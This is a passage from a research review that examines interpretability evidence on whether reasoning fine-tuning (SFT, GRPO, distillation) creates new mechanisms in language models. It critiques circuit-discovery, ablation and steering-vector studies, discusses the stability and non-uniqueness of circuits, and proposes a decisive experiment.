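Park and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits. Because competition problems have no ready-made pairs of clean and corrupted prompts like those in the box task, they made pairs using the opening words of answers. For a reasoning model, the clean prompt was a problem followed by an opening from that model's own answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". The corrupted prompt was the same problem followed by an opening from the baseline model, such as "To determine the molecular". For the baseline model, they swapped the two. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections,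 then filtered out the weaker ones.

An "emergent head" is one that appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's. On AIME 2024 problems, Park and colleagues list 32 emergent heads in the distilled 1.5B model, 34 after SFT, and 19 or 20 after GRPO, depending on the training data. About two thirds of the baseline's heads and all of its MLP blocks stayed in the circuit after distillation.

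In circuits drawn every 100 training steps, about half of the heads that emerged under SFT appeared in the first 100 steps, and most of them stayed. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that tests heads and drops those that don't help. The contrast was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B because GRPO activated many more heads late in training. The learning rate may explain part of the contrast in Qwen, because the SFT run used a rate 40 times that of the main GRPO run. Park and colleagues also tried GRPO at half the SFT rate, but they describe no SFT run at GRPO's low rate.

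The choice of prompts limits what we can learn from any of these circuits. Both prompts contain the same problem, with the same answer, and differ only in how the solution begins. A head can therefore enter the circuit because it responds to a chatty opening and helps continue that style, without doing any mathematics. Some heads may also have crossed the cut-off by chance, like the edges in Wang and colleagues' study. The baseline is the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math, whereas DeepSeek distilled R1 into the base version, so some heads that seem to have emerged in the distilled models may be heads that instruction tuning had made less important in the baseline.

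### The ablation results

Park and colleagues tested whether the emergent heads matter by setting the outputs of 5 to 10 of them to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the baseline's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, the general-knowledge test. AMC is an easier school competition than AIME, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

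| Model | Heads ablated | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| | Baseline only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distilled 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| | Baseline only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
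| | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues cite the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 on AIME 2024 as evidence that the emergent heads matter. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the model went from nine correct answers to eight. The standard error of a 30% score on 30 questions is about 8 points, more than twice the size of the fall. The model lost three questions on AIME 2025, but on AMC and GPQA, ablating baseline heads lowered the smaller model's scores more than ablating emergent ones did.

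In the 7B model, the same kind of ablation raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3, or from 12 correct answers to 16. Ablating the baseline heads raised the score by the same amount, and ablating the TriviaQA heads raised it by three answers. Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads confuse the model, but a simpler explanation for all three gains is that the model had an unlucky run when nothing was ablated.

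The paper does not report ablating random heads. Its two comparison groups are useful, but their results count against its conclusion. In the smaller model, ablating the heads selected for trivia did by far the most damage, which suggests that a few heads matter to almost everything the model writes. Without ablating random sets of heads from the same layers, we can't tell whether removing the emergent heads does more damage than removing any other 5 to 10 heads would.

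A pilot experiment in the paper's appendix came closer to a fair comparison. Park and colleagues mean-ablated two sets of five heads in the distilled 1.5B model, one emergent and one from the baseline. Ablating either set lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50. They concluded that mean ablation did not distinguish the groups well enough and chose zero ablation for the main experiments. They explain that a representative average is hard to construct when solutions vary so much. That is true, but the results may also have been similar because the two groups matter equally.

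They also ablated the "reasoning heads" in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had not had the reasoning training. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3 to 9.0, almost as low as the 8.3 it scored when they ablated the baseline's own heads. So the reasoning heads may already have contributed to performance before the training that supposedly made them emerge. Ablating about ten of the heads that emerged under SFT had a much larger effect, cutting AMC accuracy from 38.5 to nearly zero, but ablating the TriviaQA heads did almost as much damage. The results of scaling the GRPO heads are hard to interpret. Strengthening them by 30% and halving them both raised the score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and both cut the AIME 2024 score to a single correct answer.

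These results do not establish even a location claim for the emergent heads as a group. The circuits do show that EAP-IG ranks heads differently after training, and that SFT and GRPO change the ranking in different ways.

### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities that a model already has, a very small intervention should achieve much the same as full training. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained one steering vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream at every position. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means training 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion.

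The vectors came close to full fine-tuning. When trained and tested on MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 1.5% to 51.4% with the vectors and to 44.5% with full fine-tuning, while Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.8% to 22.1% with the vectors and to 27.4% with full fine-tuning. Across all 16 combinations of model, training data and test, the vectors scored 1 to 7 points lower than full fine-tuning in ten, higher in five, and the same in one.

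Sinii and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary skills. They acknowledge assuming that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has. The assumption is not strictly true, because a constant added before a nonlinear block can change what the block computes. Still, 131,000 numbers that are the same for every problem leave little room for a new problem-solving method.

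More seriously, a large part of the improvement on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, must come from learning to finish a solution and present the answer in the required form, rather than from better reasoning. In this study, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% before training. In a study by Venhoff and colleagues, described below, the same model scored 51.9% with different prompts, a more lenient way of recognising a correct answer, and sampling that was less random.

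The follow-up supports this reading. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests. The average was 14.3 before training, 42.9 with the vectors and 43.8 after full fine-tuning. But the untrained model's average rose to 24.8 when it chose its most likely token each time instead of sampling. That gain is more than a third of the improvement from training. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the same change accounted for two thirds of the improvement.

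They then trained a vector at the last layer only, where no later layer can process it. It produced about half of the full improvement, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When the researchers instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, without changing any head, the untrained model's score rose by 10 to 11 points, about a third of the gain from full training.

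This affects how to interpret Park and colleagues' circuits, which are based on comparing openings like "To determine" with openings like "Okay, so". The opening can change how well a model solves the rest of the problem, so a circuit that selects the opening is relevant to reasoning. But that circuit may only start a style of solution, while heads elsewhere carry out the solution.

Vectors in the middle layers did considerably better than the last-layer vector, reaching about 40, and nobody has worked out how. When Sinii and colleagues moved vectors trained on a base model to its instruction-tuned version, the vectors kept 55 to 94% of their benefit, which is good evidence that the directions keep roughly the same meaning through that kind of fine-tuning.

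### Knowing how and learning when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in the reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model write that kind of sentence as the reasoning model would.

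The result is a hybrid. The base model generates the text. At each token, the reasoning model also makes a prediction, and if the two agree, nothing happens. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations, picks a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. The measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

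The table gives some of the results on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models come from reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
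| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | SFT | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three tests, recovery averaged about 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four distilled ones, so the paper's title fits only the first group. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms or substantially changes old ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, the two kinds of training started from different base models. At 32 billion, they started from the same one and closed almost the same gap, yet the difference in recovery remained.

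The controls are much better than those in Park and colleagues' study. On two of the reinforcement-trained pairs, the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random cut the recovery to 20 to 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model worse than it was without steering. The hybrid steered only 5 to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement-trained pairs.

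But the base model gets a lot of help from a fully trained reasoning model, which runs beside it, identifies every token on which the two disagree, and determines what kind of step to take. Knowing where a solution is about to go wrong may be a large part of reasoning well, so "learning when" should not be considered minor. The experiment also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, enough for school problems but far fewer than R1 typically uses on competition questions. The low recovery for distilled models is weak evidence of new mechanisms because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, the training procedure may have failed to find vectors that exist.

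### A direction that triggers backtracking

One of those distilled models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often backtracks, writing "Wait" and trying another approach, while its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, does not. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran both models on the same reasoning text, which the distilled model had written. For each model, they averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the average over all positions. The two resulting steering vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

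The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack much more often, about as effectively as the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector caused any backtracking in the base model. The base model's vector does not directly raise the probability of "Wait", so later layers must convert it into backtracking. Vectors for other kinds of step had much smaller effects. Random noise also increased backtracking somewhat, which suggests that almost any disturbance can make the distilled model backtrack.

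Ward and colleagues describe this as repurposing. The base model already had the direction, but fine-tuning changed its effect. The finding supports a location claim about the direction in one distilled model. It gives only part of the mechanism, because the direction is active throughout the text and does not reliably predict when the model will backtrack. It also fits Venhoff and colleagues' result for the same pair of models, in which steering the base model recovered almost none of the gap. Because the representation is old but its effect is new, the change could be counted as either reuse or new machinery.

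### Reactivating what earlier training installed

A model can also reuse something it learned in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a no-think mode, in which the prompt already contains an empty reasoning section. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to three of these models in no-think mode. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from an average of 2,700 tokens to 7,200 and contained ten times as many expressions like "wait" and "let me check".

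The researchers suspected that GRPO was bringing back thinking mode. They multiplied the weight change by various factors, without further training, and accuracy rose to 72% but never exceeded the 74% that the original model reached in thinking mode. The altered models also began to write the tag that closes a reasoning section, although no section was open. The tag appeared about nine tenths of the way through the answer, the same place as in thinking mode. The original model never wrote the tag in 1,260 no-think answers.

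To test whether the improvement depended on the thinking mode, Zhu and colleagues found eight directions per layer that separate the two modes in the original model. While the trained 8B model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's values for the same tokens. This removed 75% of the improvement. Putting the trained model's values into the original model gave it a considerable part of the improvement.

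This is strong evidence that GRPO can improve accuracy by reactivating existing abilities. It shows little about what the model learned in pretraining, because Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 to think. It is consistent with the work of Park and colleagues, who found no heads exclusive to Qwen3-8B's thinking mode.

### What SFT and reinforcement learning leave intact

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, presented at ICML 2026, measures how much of an existing circuit survives reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It compares the important heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after each kind of training on science questions. The original model's circuit had 297 heads. About 68% of them remained in the circuit after reinforcement learning, and 52% after SFT.

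These circuits are so large that chance alone would produce much of their overlap. The original circuit contains 51.6% of the model's 576 heads. A random set of heads the size of the SFT circuit would include about 46% of the original circuit's heads, and one the size of the reinforcement-trained circuit would include about 51%. The SFT circuit's overlap is therefore only 6 points above chance, and the reinforcement-trained circuit's is about 17 points above.

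The researchers also applied reinforcement learning to the model they had already trained with SFT, so the study does not compare the two methods from the same starting point. If the percentages are right, reinforcement learning brought back some heads that SFT had removed from the circuit, rather than only preserving heads. The researchers suggest that continued training may restore circuits, but it is just as possible that the search returns a somewhat different set of heads each time. The paper does not report how well two searches of the same model agree. The direction of the result fits Venhoff and colleagues' contrast between the two methods, but the study adds little evidence for it.

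*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (NeurIPS 2025) examines SFT alone. Training on chains of thought can improve a model's reasoning while badly damaging its general performance. Using crosscoders, the study found that SFT repurposes features shared by the base and fine-tuned models and suppresses features found only in the base model. The reasoning improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated the training while blocking its effect on the shared features, but remained when they blocked its effect on the base-only features instead. If this holds, the suppression is an avoidable side effect of learning to reason.

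Blocking most of a model's features would hinder the learning of almost anything, so the blocking result is less surprising if most features are shared. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) suggests that they are. It used one crosscoder to compare a base model with its SFT version and another to compare the base model with its reinforcement-trained version. Most features had about equal strength in both models of each pair, and the rare features specific to one model followed very different patterns under the two kinds of training. A fairer test would compare the effect of blocking the shared features with that of blocking a random group that carries the same amount of the training signal. Some of the base-only features may be artefacts of the crosscoder's sparsity penalty.

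### Do the two cases conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "emergent". Fine-tuning adds no heads, so an emergent head is an existing head that ranks higher after fine-tuning. It may rank higher because its own weights now compute something different, or because earlier layers send it a stronger signal. Park and colleagues' circuits cannot distinguish between these explanations. The steering studies instead test whether the base model can produce a behaviour with help. It could do so even if fine-tuning had given twenty heads a larger part in the same computation.

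There is hardly any disagreement about reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues also think that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing knowledge and pathways. The experiments with steering vectors, the hybrids and Zhu and colleagues' exchange of activations all support this view, and they have better controls than the head counts.

The question remains open for distillation. Park and colleagues find many lasting changes in the circuits, and Venhoff and colleagues recover little of the gap. Ward and colleagues find an old direction with a new effect, while the NeurIPS study finds repurposed features. All four results would make sense if distillation kept most of a base model's representations but changed the computations that use them. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern after training on arithmetic, where old components had new connections. None of the four distillation studies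 tests this explanation directly.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could fine-tune the base version of Olmo 3 7B, whose training data is public, on the same problems with SFT and with GRPO, running each method several times. They should compare runs whose weights moved by similar amounts, so that they don't mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the method.

Researchers would then need prompts that isolate a step of reasoning. They could change a number in an earlier line of the solution, so that a correct check passes in one version and fails in the other. Unlike changing "Okay, so" to "To determine", this would keep the opening, the style and nearly all the words the same. The heads that respond to the difference would be candidates for the checking mechanism. Repeating the search on new problems, with no further training, would show how many heads "emerge"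 by chance.

The decisive step is to separate what a head computes from what it receives. Researchers can give the candidate heads in the fine-tuned model their old weights, or keep the new weights and supply the inputs that the base model would have at the same tokens. The two explanations predict different results:

| Weights of the candidate heads | Inputs to those heads | If old heads receive new signals | If the heads compute something new |
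|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Full improvement | Full improvement |
| Base | Fine-tuned | Most of it remains | Most of it disappears |
| Fine-tuned | Base | Most of it disappears | Some of it may remain |

If restoring a head's old weights removes the improvement, the head may have gained a new function or only become stronger. To tell which, researchers should scale up the old head's output to match the new one's. If that restores the improvement, fine-tuning amplified the head rather than giving it a new function. Researchers should also run the whole comparison on MLP blocks, because fine-tuning could add a new computation there without changing any head.

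*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives two reasons to be careful with the controls. The first is that the heads that look most important in any sample score highly partly by chance, so the paper selects heads on one set of data and tests them on another, against matched heads. The second is that a common shortcut for switching off a head can give meaningless results. The model mixes the outputs of its heads in a final matrix before adding them to the residual stream, so zeroing a slice after that matrix does not remove one particular head. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects measured with the shortcut had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.06).

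Thirty AIME questions would be far too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 30.0% to 26.7%, the researchers would need about 2,900 independent answers in each condition. They would need fewer if they tested every condition on the same questions, or if they scored whether the model catches the planted mistake instead of whether it solves the whole problem.

If the old weights preserved most of the improvement in both kinds of model, and matched random heads gave the same result as the candidates, the case for new reasoning heads would no longer hold. If the old weights preserved it after GRPO but not after distillation, the result would directly support Venhoff and colleagues' division between the two methods, and researchers could no longer assume that an account of a base model's heads also applies to a distilled model.

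## Is a circuit specific to its task, and would another method find it?

Recent tests cast doubt on two assumptions that researchers usually make when they compare a model's circuit for a task before and after fine-tuning. The first is that the circuit is specific to that task. The second is that searching again with other prompts or another method would find much the same circuit.

### Reuse and specificity

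Li and Subramani tested both questions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", naming the person who receives something in a sentence about two people, picking an object's colour from a list of options, answering an easier set of school science questions, and answering a harder set. None of the tasks requires several written steps.

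Li and Subramani found circuits with EAP-IG and a newer method, relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies a difference in activations by a gradient, but it changes how the gradient is passed backwards so that total importance stays the same from layer to layer. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They ran the whole procedure once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with single neurons.

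Reuse measures how much of each prompt's circuit the task circuit covers. If $S$ is the task circuit and $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ out of $n$,

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

The specificity gap compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the others. If $d_{A,B}$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, then with six tasks

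$$\text{gap}_A = d_{A,A} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} d_{A,B}.$$

Suppose that ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, while ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 40 points on average. The gap is 30 points. A gap of zero would mean the addition circuit matters no more for addition than circuits for other tasks, such as answering science questions, do on average.

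| Units and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

When the units are heads and blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG finds are hardly specific to their task. They still do well on the tests that most papers report, since EAP-IG finds nearly the same circuit for every prompt of a task, and removing that circuit does far more harm than removing a random set of units. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but a typical prompt shares only about 4% of its important neurons with the task circuit.

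A floor effect may explain part of the low gap. If ablating any of the six circuits breaks the model completely, all six look equally damaging. Results from much smaller circuits give some support for this. When Li and Subramani limited each circuit to the top 1% of heads and blocks, the addition circuit was specific in most models. They also split pairs of circuits into shared and unshared parts, using only components that appear for every prompt. Ablating the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, ablating the unshared parts did at least as much damage to other tasks as to the circuit's own task, which a floor effect can't easily explain.

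Instruction tuning barely changed the gap for circuits of heads and blocks. Under EAP-IG, it went from 0.4 to 1.1 points in Gemma and from −0.6 to 0.2 in Llama. The gap for neuron circuits rose by 5 to 7 points, perhaps only because the tuned models started with higher accuracy on several tasks, so their accuracy could fall further.

### Measuring overlap

The Jaccard index measures how similar two circuits are, by dividing the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either:

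$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit shares an average of 26 components with another task's circuit. Another 31 appear only in the addition circuit and 32 only in the other one. The index is therefore about 26 / (26 + 31 + 32) = 0.29. Two random circuits that each contain 10% of a model would have an index of about 0.05.

Across all models and pairs of tasks, EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlap by 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap by 0.23. Changing the method therefore changes the circuit more than changing the task from addition to science questions does.

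The two Gemma models raise the average overlap to 0.56; their own overlap, calculated from the counts, is about 0.8. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit contains about 24 of them and no heads. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 must share at least 22. The random control should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but only two blocks lie outside the circuit, so the necessity figures for Gemma deserve little weight. In the Llama and Qwen models, the overlap is around 0.4, and the specificity gap is still close to zero.

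The overlap of 0.23 may partly reflect a weakness of RelP, whose circuits of heads and blocks have only slightly more effect than random ones. But that can't explain the low overlap between neuron circuits, which is just 0.16 even though both methods find circuits with a necessity of about 0.5. Two mostly different sets of neurons can evidently matter equally for a task.

### Choosing the unit

Heads and blocks may be too coarse as units for a circuit, and neurons too fine. Li and Subramani therefore repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B with features from public sparse autoencoders, a natural intermediate unit. Average reuse was 17%, compared with 9% for neurons and over 90% for heads and blocks. The features were about as specific as neurons and gave circuits with only a tenth as many units, but the circuits were still not both stable and specific.

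The task of naming the recipient suggests why a fixed set of features for a task may not exist. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own most important features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. The shared features seem to represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out "Frodo" or "Mary" change with the name. A mechanism can work the same way on every prompt but use different features each time, just as a procedure in a program handles different values. A fixed list of features can't describe such a mechanism.

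### Several circuits that pass the same tests

The disagreement between methods might only mean that one of them is inaccurate. But even a perfect search can fail to find a unique circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a network so small that anyone can check it. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

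$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B.$$

The network's output is always equal to its input. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to zero.

| Circuit | Output when $X=0$ | Output when $X=1$ | Matches the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| $B$ only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |

Three circuits have perfect faithfulness. More data won't distinguish them, since these are all the possible inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one that contains both $A$ and $B$, but leaves $A$ and $B$ tied.

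Different interventions can distinguish the candidate circuits. If $X$ is set to 0 and $A$ is forced to 1, the full network outputs 1. The circuit with only $B$ has no working $A$ to force, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 refutes the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every case correctly. In this example, the researcher knew which interventions would distinguish the candidates. In a language model, the backup routes may work only in some contexts, and finding the right interventions is an open problem.

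If a base model contains both routes, a search might return $A$ before fine-tuning and $B$ afterwards because their scores have changed slightly. Fine-tuning would then appear to have replaced one circuit with another, even though both were present before and after.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that the problem grows quickly in slightly larger networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own.

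Each of these circuits also allows several explanations. XOR can be "at least one input is on, but not both", or "the first is on and the second off, or the reverse". The two formulas give the same answers through different intermediate steps. To decide which one a network uses, the researchers treated each neuron as a logic gate, which requires choosing a threshold above which the neuron counts as on. In another network of the same shape, with the threshold at −0.003, one neuron is off only when both inputs are 1. With the threshold at 0.321, the same neuron is on only when both inputs are 0. Both readings can be part of a consistent explanation of the whole circuit. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 such explanations.

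Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for where the network might carry them out. They used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that makes the same swap in the network and in the algorithm and checks that their answers change in the same way. This test is stronger than faithfulness and similar to the one that separated $A$ from $B$. In total, 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the neurons passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

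Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network in that experiment had exactly one.

These counts exaggerate the practical problem. A circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection are counted as two, so many of the explanations must be near-duplicates. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to use its parameters for far more than four tasks. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Language models also have backup components, which puts them in much the same situation as the two-node network.

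### Findings in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the photographs. The analysis tested so many spots that some were bound to pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and proposes a similar check for neural networks, in which researchers repeat their whole analysis on a network with random weights. Such a network can't have learned the mechanism they are looking for, so if the results look just as good, the original finding is weak evidence of what the model learned in training. Earlier work had found apparently interpretable SAE features in random transformers, and multiple circuit explanations in small random networks.

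The paper applies the check to probes. In BERT, an older language model, a probe could tell positive from negative film reviews at every layer, far better than chance. But when the researchers reset BERT's weights at random 100 times and trained new probes, no layer of the real model did significantly better than the random versions. Random layers preserve information about individual words, and words such as "awful" reveal a lot about whether a review is positive or negative. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

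A model can also pass the check. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe can estimate where a named place lies on the map. The initial word vectors alone account for about 45% of the variation in location. Randomised layers lowered this to 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance. Training had therefore improved the probe's estimates, though by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

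A random network is too weak a control for a claim about fine-tuning. The paper also lists partly trained checkpoints as possible controls, and the base model is one of these. A circuit or probe that looks just as convincing in the base model can't be evidence of something that fine-tuning created. Li and Subramani ran a similar comparison on checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining, when the model was still near chance on most of the tasks, and then fell, so high reuse is not evidence that a model has a mechanism for the task.

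### How much EAP-IG results vary

Most of the circuit studies of fine-tuned reasoning rely on EAP-IG, including those that count new connections or heads after training. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG vary when the model stays the same. It tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B on three simple tasks: naming a recipient, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a date range with a later year.

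They drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each sample. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. For two circuits of equal size, that means about 28% of the connections in each are missing from the other. A study that finds 28% new connections after fine-tuning may therefore have found no effect of fine-tuning, unless its search is more stable than this one. The base and instruction-tuned Llama models were about equally unstable.

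Freshly generated prompts and paraphrases gave higher overlaps, of 0.79 and 0.80. This is odd, because fresh prompts should differ from the original set at least as much as a resample does. The paper takes this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than its individual connections. However, the averages for paraphrases leave out the verb task, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

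The method's settings can affect which circuit is found more than the data does. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the researchers tried seven combinations of estimation method, averaging rule and type of ablation on the same prompts. For the task about years, one combination gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10, with only 3 of the 35 distinct connections in both (an overlap of 0.086). The two circuits are about equally faithful, giving a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. This is the two-node problem in a fine-tuned language model. On the task of naming a recipient, two settings produced circuits with an overlap of 0.071, but this is unsurprising because neither circuit was faithful, and both disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts.

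Some of the variation comes from real differences between prompts. When the researchers patched every connection in GPT-2 small instead of estimating its effect, the effect of a typical connection still varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With plain EAP, the variation often exceeded the average. More prompts and better estimates would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't show which of two working routes to prefer. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat instability as consistent with the existence of more than one valid circuit rather than as proof of it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

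### Grouping the inputs first

Circuits may also vary because a single task can involve several mechanisms, and each sample has a different mix of them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created a clear case by combining addition problems with prompts about objects in boxes. They used EAP-IG to search for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of connections. They score faithfulness as 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated model.

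| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is two circuits put together. Of its connections, 28% appear in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. It still looks like an excellent explanation of both tasks, and its faithfulness scores would not reveal that it combines two circuits.

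Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks by changing the wording, subject matter or complexity of the prompts. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants across three models did each variant's circuit work on the other. In 86 pairs, one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits the earlier finding by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that models look up an item differently depending on its position in a list.

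To address this, they score every connection separately for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and then find one circuit per cluster. The method doesn't need labels for which variant each prompt belongs to, and the resulting circuits differed in which prompts they could handle.

Clustering produces groups even when the data contain no real ones, though, and here it uses scores for single prompts, which are the noisiest. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses. Their count of failed transfers is also uncertain, because they allowed for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuits. Pairs of circuits that transferred in neither direction had a median overlap of 0.45, not far below the 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Repeating the search on resampled prompts would show how many of the 86 one-way failures persist.

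If fine-tuning a model to reason leads it to use one existing mechanism more often and another less, a single averaged circuit will change even though both mechanisms stay the same. Separate circuits for each group would reveal the change in proportions, which could keep researchers from concluding that the mechanisms themselves had changed.

### Shared benchmarks

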